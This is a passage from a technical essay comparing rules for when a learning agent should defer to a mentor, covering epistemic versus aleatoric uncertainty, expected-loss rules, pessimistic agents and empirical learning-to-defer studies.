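An agent that deferred whenever it could not predict the outcome would never stop deferring in case A, because each new coin is as unpredictable as the last. Disagreement-based rules avoid this. If every plausible model gives the mentor a 50% chance of calling heads, Cohen and colleagues' imitator has no reason to defer. In their simulation, the travel agent's choices stayed random, and the imitator learned to make equally random choices by itself. Plaut and colleagues' agent predicts only what the mentor would do, not the outcome.

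In case B, though, the same behavior leads to large losses. Suppose each round has a new coin, the mentor sees how it lands, and deferring carries a loss of 0.1. The agent's models agree that each coin is fair, so an agent that defers only when its models disagree stops deferring and loses 0.5 per round on average, or about 500 over 1,000 rounds. It would have lost 100 by deferring every time.

The table shows expected total losses over 1,000 rounds, where each deferral adds 0.1 to the loss. In case C, the question and its answer are the same in every round.

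| Case | Never defer | Always defer | Defer while the answer is uncertain | Defer while the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin not yet tossed | 500 | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| B: mentor sees each new coin | 500 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| C: mentor knows a fixed answer | 500 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Disagreement gives the best result in A and C and the worst in B. The agent cannot do better by refining its models of the coin, because they are already correct given what it observes.

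*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar driving example. The correct action is the XOR of three observations, one of which comes from side cameras. With all three, a learner can copy a human driver perfectly and earn the maximum reward of 1. Without the side cameras, every policy available to the learner earns 0.5, although the driver still earns 1.

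A hidden fact causes much less trouble if it stays the same from round to round. If one coin stays covered for all 1,000 rounds and the mentor knows which way it landed, the agent can learn what it needs from a single deferral, as in case C. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses this idea to imitate experts with privileged information, by inferring the hidden facts from the history so far. If each round has a new coin, the history contains no information about the next one.

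Even when the agent needs to learn a fact that stays the same, it has to get the information from the mentor. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) discusses an error called "causal delusion". In the covered-coin example, an agent could learn from records of past games that mentors who have seen the coin always repeat their previous call. Playing alone, it guesses in the first round and then repeats that guess, as if someone who had seen the coin had made it. In half of all games, it is wrong in every round. One known remedy is to query the mentor in the situations the agent itself meets, and here one query in the first round is enough.

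### What the guarantees assume about the mentor

None of the three guarantees promises that the agent will do as well as a mentor who sees each new coin. The reasons differ.

The world-models in Cohen and Hutter's agent predict rewards from the history and the chosen action, regardless of who chose it. In case B, "heads" always wins when the mentor calls it and wins half the time when the agent does. No world-model of this type can be correct, so the assumption that the true world-model is on the agent's list fails. The deferral rule also misses the mentor's advantage. Once the agent has learned that its own calls win half the time, it predicts the same for the mentor's calls and so estimates that the mentor would do no better.

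For the imitator, the bound on deferrals still holds, and the agent still learns to choose actions with the same probabilities as the mentor. Both call heads half the time, but only the mentor's calls match the coins. Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases from their stronger results by assuming a "fair" environment, in which an action has the same effect whoever chose it. Those results limit how much events can differ from those under the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear what imitation achieves without fairness.

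Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's action is a fixed function of the input, which the agent also sees. A covered coin looks the same every time, so it becomes familiar almost immediately, and the agent then defers only on randomly chosen rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists "total observability" among the assumptions that future work could relax.

The assumption is common in research on learning from experts. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that popular methods require the learner to observe everything the expert used. They give an exact test, based on a causal diagram, for whether imitation is still possible when the learner can't observe all of it. Where imitation is impossible, as with a new coin in each round, deferring may still work well because the agent doesn't have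 to learn the mentor's skill.

### Measuring the mentor's advantage

One repair is to include the mentor's extra information in the agent's models. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides hidden factors into those the expert observes and those the expert does not. Both look like noise to the agent. The coin is a hidden factor that the mentor observes in case B but not in case A.

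The agent cannot work out which case it is in from the mentor's calls alone, because a mentor who guesses and one who has seen the coins both call an even mix of heads and tails. The agent also has to find out, at least sometimes, whether the calls were right.

If the agent sees the result whenever it defers, it could defer for ten rounds as a trial and continue only if the mentor is right every time. In case B, the mentor passes and the total loss is 100. In case A, a guessing mentor has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so the agent almost always stops after the trial, having lost about 1 more than if it had never deferred. The trial can save 400 in case B, so it is worthwhile if the agent gives that case a probability above about 0.3%.

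The agent's uncertainty about each coin is aleatoric in its own model, but its uncertainty about the mentor is epistemic and shrinks during the trial. A designer could therefore make the disagreement rule work during the trial by giving the agent rival models of the mentor's accuracy. But once all the models imply that the mentor sees the coins, they no longer disagree, and the rule would make the agent stop deferring just when it had learned that deferring helps. From then on, the agent has to compare expected losses to decide whether to defer.

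*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that makes such comparisons while it is still learning how to use the answers. In each round, the agent either makes its own prediction or pays an expert for one, which it corrects using what it has learned about that expert. It always sees the true outcome, but it sees an expert's answer only if it has paid for it.

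Suppose a weather service's forecasts have a squared error of 10, of which 9 comes from running three degrees too high. The agent's own forecasts have a squared error of 4, and the service charges a fee of 2. If the agent buys the service's forecasts and uses them unchanged, its total loss is 12, so it should rely on its own. If it learns to subtract three degrees, the total falls to 3 and buying is better. But the agent's early corrections are poor, so the service looks worse than it is. If the agent stops buying at that point, it gets no more forecasts from which to learn the correction.

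Montreuil and colleagues deal with this by bounding how much of the observed loss could be due to unfinished corrections. Their agent favors consulting an expert while the expert's corrected error could still be low enough to justify the fee. Over *T* rounds, its total expected loss exceeds that of the best policy by at most an amount that grows like √*T* log *T*, so the average excess per round goes to zero. The best policy has access to all the relevant probabilities, but must choose an expert and a correction of the permitted kind before it receives the answer.

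This guarantee can cover case B, because it allows the expert's answer to depend on things the agent never observes. But it requires that the agent's own risk and the expert's corrected risk both follow linear models of what the agent can see, and that one fixed model describes the best corrections. In tests on four streams of data, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

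A simpler fix is for the agent to keep deferring at random on a small share of rounds and check the results. With a 2% chance per round, it makes about 20 checks in 1,000 rounds, which adds a loss of about 2 in case A. The agent should keep checking because the mentor's access can change. If the mentor starts to see the coins halfway through, the agent waits about 50 rounds for its next check and loses about 20 in the meantime. It can then run a short trial to test whether a correct call was luck.

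The agents of Plaut and colleagues already defer at random, but they use the mentor's answers only to predict the mentor's actions and never see how well those actions turn out. A designer could still check whether the mentor keeps departing from the agent's predictions on familiar inputs, which would be a warning sign that the mentor is either choosing at random or using something the agent doesn't have.

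Checks of this type are more of a burden when the mentor is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a language model backed by human experts with limited capacity. Their feedback arrives late and only for the cases the system defers, and the penalty for deferring depends on how busy they are. An agent in that position could make most of its checks when the experts have time to spare.

### Worst cases and unknown disasters

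Another weakness of the pessimistic agent is that its choices depend on which models the designer listed, because it judges each plan by the worst case among them. The decision about the command that might destroy a company's records depended on the designer's list in the same way.

With Cohen and Hutter's way of selecting models, the agent's decision also depends on how the designer divides probability among similar models. Suppose one model with 99% of the weight predicts that a command is safe, and another with 1% predicts disaster. With β at 95%, the agent keeps only the first model and runs the command. Now suppose the designer replaces the safe model with 200 variants that differ only in irrelevant details, each with a weight of 0.495%. The chance of disaster is still 1%, but the disaster model is now the most probable single model, so the agent keeps it and judges the command by it.

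A pessimist can reply that the design is meant to make the agent cautious about models nobody has ruled out. Cohen and Hutter start from the problem that designers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment. Assigning a larger loss to a disaster makes an agent more cautious without relying on labels, but only if the designer can name the disaster in advance.

Their solution uses a very broad class of world-models. For any event that has never happened, the class includes a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's observations can't count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the true one so far. As long as the agent keeps this model in its worst-case set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else, or defers if every option has a worst-case value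 that low.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where *w* is the initial weight of the true world-model and *c* is the initial weight of the disaster model as a fraction of *w*. (The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.) If *w* is 1% and *c* is one tenth, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β above 99.999%. They note that an initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could make *w* much larger in practice.

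This is a good reply for actions that nobody has tried. If no one has run the command on the company's server, running it is unprecedented however the designer labels the 1% risk, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the first attempt to the mentor. But the designer has to choose β and the initial weights, and no choice is neutral. Once the mentor runs the command safely, that refutes the model that predicted disaster, and the agent's next decision may again depend on whether the remaining risk appears as chance within one model or as disagreement between several models.

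## How well the quantities in each rule can be estimated

Most of the agents in the worked examples knew the numbers their rules required, but a real agent has to estimate them. An agent that defers on epistemic uncertainty has to estimate the epistemic part of its uncertainty, while one that follows the expected-loss rule has to estimate its own expected loss and the mentor's.

Small estimation errors add little loss under the expected-loss rule. The agent's choice depends only on whether *L*<sub>agent</sub> exceeds *L*<sub>mentor</sub> + *c*. If its estimate of the difference between these two is off by at most 0.1, the error can reverse the choice only if the true difference is at most 0.1, so the wrong choice adds at most 0.1 to the loss. An error that raises both estimates equally does not change the choice.

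A rule that uses epistemic uncertainty can lead to a loss even when the agent's estimate is perfect. In case B, where the mentor had seen the coin, the agent had a perfect estimate and lost 0.4 by acting.

### Separating the two parts

If a decomposition measures two different things, its two parts should not always rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The study used twelve methods that give a range of plausible predictions for each image, for instance by training several networks. It split each method's uncertainty with the entropy formula and ranked the images by each part. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

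The correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93. ICLR Blogposts gives the overall range as 0.8 to 0.999. It also reports that the aleatoric part detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic part did, and that the epistemic part was about as good as the aleatoric part at predicting where human annotators would disagree. At the upper end of this range, an agent that defers on the 20% of images with the most epistemic uncertainty would defer on almost the same images if it used aleatoric uncertainty instead.

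Some correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rare in the training data and a network's epistemic uncertainty about them should be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing a method that measures an image's distance from the training data with an unrelated one that uses an ordinary network's predictions.

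Later results on the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates vary widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.91, even though it used a separate method for each estimate. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which covers object tracking in video, reports correlations below 0.1. But a low correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are good, since independent random numbers would also have a low correlation.

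The way a network is trained seems to explain part of the variation. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced some training labels with random ones, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. When they had trained a whole network to represent uncertainty about its own parameters, the percentage change in mutual information was at most 4% of the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final part to represent this uncertainty, the figure was 74% to 183%. They suggest that the 2024 correlations reflect the training as much as the formula.

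None of these tests compares the estimates with a correct answer. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) does, by taking the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes from functions drawn from a known distribution and noise of a known size. This makes it possible to calculate how much of each kind of uncertainty an ideal learner would have after seeing the data.

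Across the 17 methods tested, the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the correct values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The correct values for the two parts were themselves correlated at 0.42 when the epistemic part was measured by how much the plausible functions vary. By that measure, the correlation between a method's two estimates was within 0.15 of the correct one for all but one of the methods with a reported comparison, so the problem looks less severe than it did in 2024.

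A rank correlation of 0.69 may be good enough for an agent with a fixed number of deferrals, which only has to find the most uncertain cases. An agent that defers when the epistemic part exceeds *c* needs more than a ranking, because it has to know the size of that part in units of loss.

Wizgall and colleagues had correct values only because they had chosen the distribution of functions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that real data contain no true value for epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the learner's assumptions as well as on the data. A designer therefore can't train an agent to report it in the way one trains an agent to report probabilities. To see what goes wrong, suppose an agent reports a spread of possible values θ for a coin's chance of heads, and the designer scores the report by its average squared error. If *y* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and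 θ̄ is the mean of the reported values, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Any spread adds to the loss, so the agent does best by reporting a single value with complete certainty, however many tosses it has seen. Adding a prior prevents this, but then the reported uncertainty depends partly on the prior.

### What mutual information estimates

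Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is meant to estimate how much uncertainty more data would remove. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual reduction.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has never seen a coin tossed and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. It predicts heads with probability one half, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over the plausible coins is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. But unlimited tosses would remove the whole bit if the coin always lands heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The figure of 0.28 is right on average over the coins the agent considers plausible, but it can be far off for the actual coin.

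Mutual information is a much better forecast of how much the agent will learn from the next toss. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the toss gives the agent exactly 0.28 bits of information about the coin's chance of heads.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simple models where they could calculate everything exactly. They trained the models on between 1 and 1,000 observations and repeated each test 50 times. Mutual information was closer to how much one more observation would reveal about the model's parameters than to how much the uncertainty of its predictions would fall in the long run. Both differences shrank as the number of observations grew.

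They also looked at experiments in which a model chooses the next examples for people to label. Total entropy better estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty, but choosing examples by mutual information produced more accurate models. They argue that the choice of the next few examples should depend on what the model would learn from those examples, rather than from unlimited data. They don't claim that mutual information is always the better choice.

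This supports using mutual information to choose which questions to defer when the agent will learn from the mentor's answers. However, mutual information is a poor measure of how much of the agent's present uncertainty a mentor could remove.

### The agent's own expected loss

A designer can check the agent's estimates of expected loss against results, but can't check its estimates of epistemic uncertainty that way. If the agent is wrong on about a tenth of the cases where it estimated a 10% chance of error, the estimate is good. Total uncertainty also seems easier to estimate than its aleatoric or epistemic part. When Mucsányi and colleagues let their classifiers abstain on the most uncertain images, nearly every method did well, and few did better than an ordinary network's confidence.

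The expected-loss rule uses the agent's averaged prediction, so the estimated loss is only as accurate as that average. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an agent's expected loss under its own beliefs is not guaranteed to be accurate. If the agent's models are all wrong in the same way, averaging their predictions doesn't help.

Wizgall and colleagues separate this problem from ordinary lack of data. Under squared error, the avoidable part of an agent's expected loss is the variance among the functions that remain plausible, plus the squared distance between the agent's prediction and the best prediction the data allow, which they call the "deployment gap". Suppose the plausible functions average 15 with a variance of 1, but the agent's models average 10, also with a variance of 1. The agent's avoidable loss is 1 + (15 − 10)² = 26, but the variance among its models gives an estimate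 of only 1. For all 17 methods, the epistemic estimates tracked the variance more closely than they tracked the total avoidable loss.

Errors in an agent's estimate of its expected loss are most dangerous when an input is unlike its training data. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of its answers about scans from a new type of machine but is right only 60% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.01 when the real figure is 0.4. If the loss from deferring is 0.1 and the mentor is always right, the agent should defer on these scans. Instead it answers them all itself, which adds an average of 0.3 to the loss on each. So an agent that ignores the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still has to detect unfamiliar inputs.

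Unfamiliarity is one of the things people mean by epistemic uncertainty, so defenders of the epistemic rule could take this as a point in their favor. But the agent can use the signal to correct its loss estimate without deferring on everything unfamiliar. If it has been wrong on 40% of similarly unfamiliar scans, it should put its expected loss at 0.4. It then defers to a mentor who knows the new machine, but not to one who would have to guess between two answers, because deferring to the second mentor would have a total expected loss of 0.6.

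Robot experiments by Keller and colleagues show why the correction is better than deferring automatically. When they added mild noise to the camera images, their measures of unfamiliarity rose, but the robot succeeded as often as before. When they blacked out the camera on the robot's wrist, the robot always failed, while a supervisor trained for this succeeded half the time. When they hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the robot, although the supervisor had been trained for that too. All three inputs were unfamiliar to the robot, but only the blackout was a good reason to defer.

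The correction requires a record of errors on unfamiliar inputs, and such records are inherently scarce. A designer can create some by altering familiar inputs, as Mucsányi and colleagues did with increasingly distorted photographs. On ImageNet, the classifiers' accuracy fell below 25%, but their uncertainty estimates still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as on undistorted images. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty estimates deteriorated along with the accuracy. The wider range of images in ImageNet may explain the difference.

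A method that recognizes one kind of unfamiliar input may not recognize another. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on chemical measurements of white wines, then used each method's epistemic estimates to pick out red wines. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, measuring only the distance from the training data scored 0.98, because most red wines are far from any white wine in the data. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, groups of separately trained networks did best, at up to 0.67. The two methods that had best estimated epistemic uncertainty in the main test scored 0.53 and 0.55.

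Some inputs, such as a command that nobody has ever run, will have no record, so the designer has to assume a loss. If the assumed loss is high enough, the agent defers whenever an input is sufficiently unfamiliar and the mentor seems competent, which in practice is very close to the epistemic rule. The two approaches differ mainly when there is evidence about how the agent performs on unfamiliar inputs.

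### The mentor's expected loss

To estimate the mentor's loss, a designer needs cases that the mentor has answered and whose correct answers are known. If the mentor is right 80% of the time, 20 such cases give an estimate of the mentor's accuracy with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and 400 cases reduce the error to 2 points. The expected-loss rule requires an estimate for each kind of input, so a designer who distinguishes ten kinds needs ten times as many cases.

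*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces the number of past decisions needed from each expert by training one model on many experts. The model summarizes a few of an expert's past decisions and uses the summary to predict whether that expert would be right about other images. The designer uses these predictions in place of the missing records to train the deferral system, which can also use the summary to adapt to a new expert.

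The hardest test on CIFAR-10 gave the model only 20 labels from each expert, two for each kind of object. As the number of labels grew, the deferral system quickly approached the performance of one trained on complete records. But the experts were simulated, and each was always right about eight of the ten kinds of object and always wrong about the other two, so a single label showed whether an expert knew that kind. A human expert's skill also varies within a kind, so the system would need more labels to estimate it.

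A mentor's skill can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a public image-labeling dataset whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks.

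One study compared a deferral system that assumes the expert's accuracy is constant with two that allow it to change. The first of these learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. The second uses the expert's recent record, which it can observe only on cases it has deferred. For simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, the record-based system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than the one that assumes constant accuracy. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

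In simulated chest X-ray work, accounting for the radiologists' drift raised a performance score from 0.79 to 0.84, and from 0.77 to 0.81 for emergency patients. On this score, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller. On posts that might contain hate speech, the gains were 0.4 to 1.4 points.

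Most of the benefit came from knowing when experts tend to tire. The system with separate rules for each position did about as well as the one that used the expert's record. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about whether the experts had been right, the record-based system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in one expert's accuracy.

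An agent that overestimates its mentor keeps deferring and corrects its estimate when the results are poor, but one that underestimates its mentor may stop deferring and never discover the error. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered. They suggest occasional deferrals, like the random checks in the previous section.

If every mistake has a loss of 1, ignoring an 11-point fall in a mentor's accuracy is a serious error, but it adds at most 0.11 to the loss of a decision. The overconfident agent with the new scanner loses 0.3 on every scan. The worst errors in estimating the mentor's loss probably come from using one average for a mentor who is excellent on some inputs and useless on others. In both cases, the loss comes from applying a figure that is right overall to inputs where it is badly wrong.

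### Direct comparisons of deferral signals

Toure and Stephens ran the most detailed comparison of deferral signals. They used 39,970 photographs of the retina to train a network to grade diabetic eye disease. The two most severe of the four grades required treatment. For each of 7,948 test photographs, the network made 30 predictions, each with different plausible parameters. Ten deferral policies then ranked the photographs.

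Toure and Stephens removed the photographs that each policy ranked highest. Among the remaining eyes that needed treatment, they measured the share that the network had classified as safe. They repeated this at every possible deferral rate and combined the results into one score. The table shows five of the ten policies. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| What the policy ranks by | Score over all deferral rates | Share missed when deferring on 20% |
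|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty (entropy) | 0.604 | 40% |
| Probability that the predicted grade is wrong | 0.639 | 44% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 34% |
| Variance for the two severe grades, added together | 0.650 | 41% |
| Best per-grade score | 0.285 | 30% |

The per-grade score divides mutual information approximately among the grades. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability that one prediction gives to grade *k*, and *p̄*<sub>*k*</sub> is its average over all 30, the score is

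$$C_k=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

Dividing the variance by the average probability keeps rare grades from getting tiny scores. The most severe grade had an average probability of about 0.06, so its score is about eight times its variance. The best policy used the larger of the scores for the two severe grades.

Here the epistemic signals clearly beat total uncertainty, as long as the designer chose the right one. The ranking also depended on how the network generated its predictions. When Toure and Stephens instead switched off random parts of an ordinary network, the result for the per-grade score, which had won before, worsened from 0.285 to 0.419, about level with mutual information at 0.425. The best result was now 0.197, from a policy that looks for predictions that shift probability between a safe grade and a severe one. That policy also won with five separately trained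 networks.

This is weaker evidence against the expected-loss rule than it seems. The test counted only one kind of error, calling a diseased eye safe, while entropy measures uncertainty across all the grades. Suppose the network gives one eye a 55% chance of the mildest grade and a 45% chance of the next, both safe, and gives another a 90% chance of the mildest grade and a 10% chance of the most severe. Entropy ranks the first eye higher, at 0.99 bits compared with 0.47. But if missing an eye that needs treatment has a loss of 8 and any other error a loss of 1, expected loss ranks the second eye higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.45.

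None of the ten policies used a loss of this kind. The obvious policy to try would rank the eyes that the network is about to classify as safe by their predicted probability of needing treatment. Toure and Stephens also removed the deferred photographs, so the test had no mentor who could make mistakes. The test shows that mutual information beats entropy at preventing one serious error, but not whether it beats an expected loss that weights that error properly.

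Keller and colleagues did include a fallible mentor, who succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with 24% for the robot at first and about half after further training. The epistemic measures did better overall, but not uniformly. On a scale where 0 is random referral and 1 is referral with perfect hindsight, one of the four measures of disagreement between two robots scored 0.20, below the best of the mainly aleatoric measures at 0.29. The study also compared epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, not with total uncertainty.

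The advantage also shrank as the robot learned. The four best measures scored between 0.63 and 0.65 before the further training and between 0.20 and 0.39 afterward. By then the robot had seen some demonstrations of every task, so telling familiar tasks from new ones helped less.

The same experiments compare the epistemic proxy with a small record of actual losses, consisting of one past attempt by the robot and one by the supervisor from each starting situation. Keller and colleagues ranked the situations within each task by how much better the supervisor had done. In ordinary situations this ranking scored 0.27, while the best uncertainty measure scored 0.11. When the researchers altered the robot's inputs, the ranking scored 0.21 and the uncertainty measures scored between 0.40 and 0.46. Even one past attempt by each can therefore be more useful than an epistemic measure, at least when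 the situations are familiar.

For agents built on language models, even overall confidence is hard to estimate. Lin and colleagues found that confidence estimates taken from the agents' own responses did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. This is little evidence about whether an epistemic measure would help, but an agent that used its stated confidence to calculate its expected loss might do no better than one that counted its steps.

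None of these three comparisons gave the mentor side information. Toure and Stephens had no mentor, Lin and colleagues tested how well confidence predicts success, and the robot's supervisor observed nothing the robot didn't. This favors epistemic measures. A harder test would be to train the robot without its wrist camera but still show the supervisor that camera's images. With enough demonstrations, the robot's epistemic uncertainty would be low even when only the wrist camera shows what to do.
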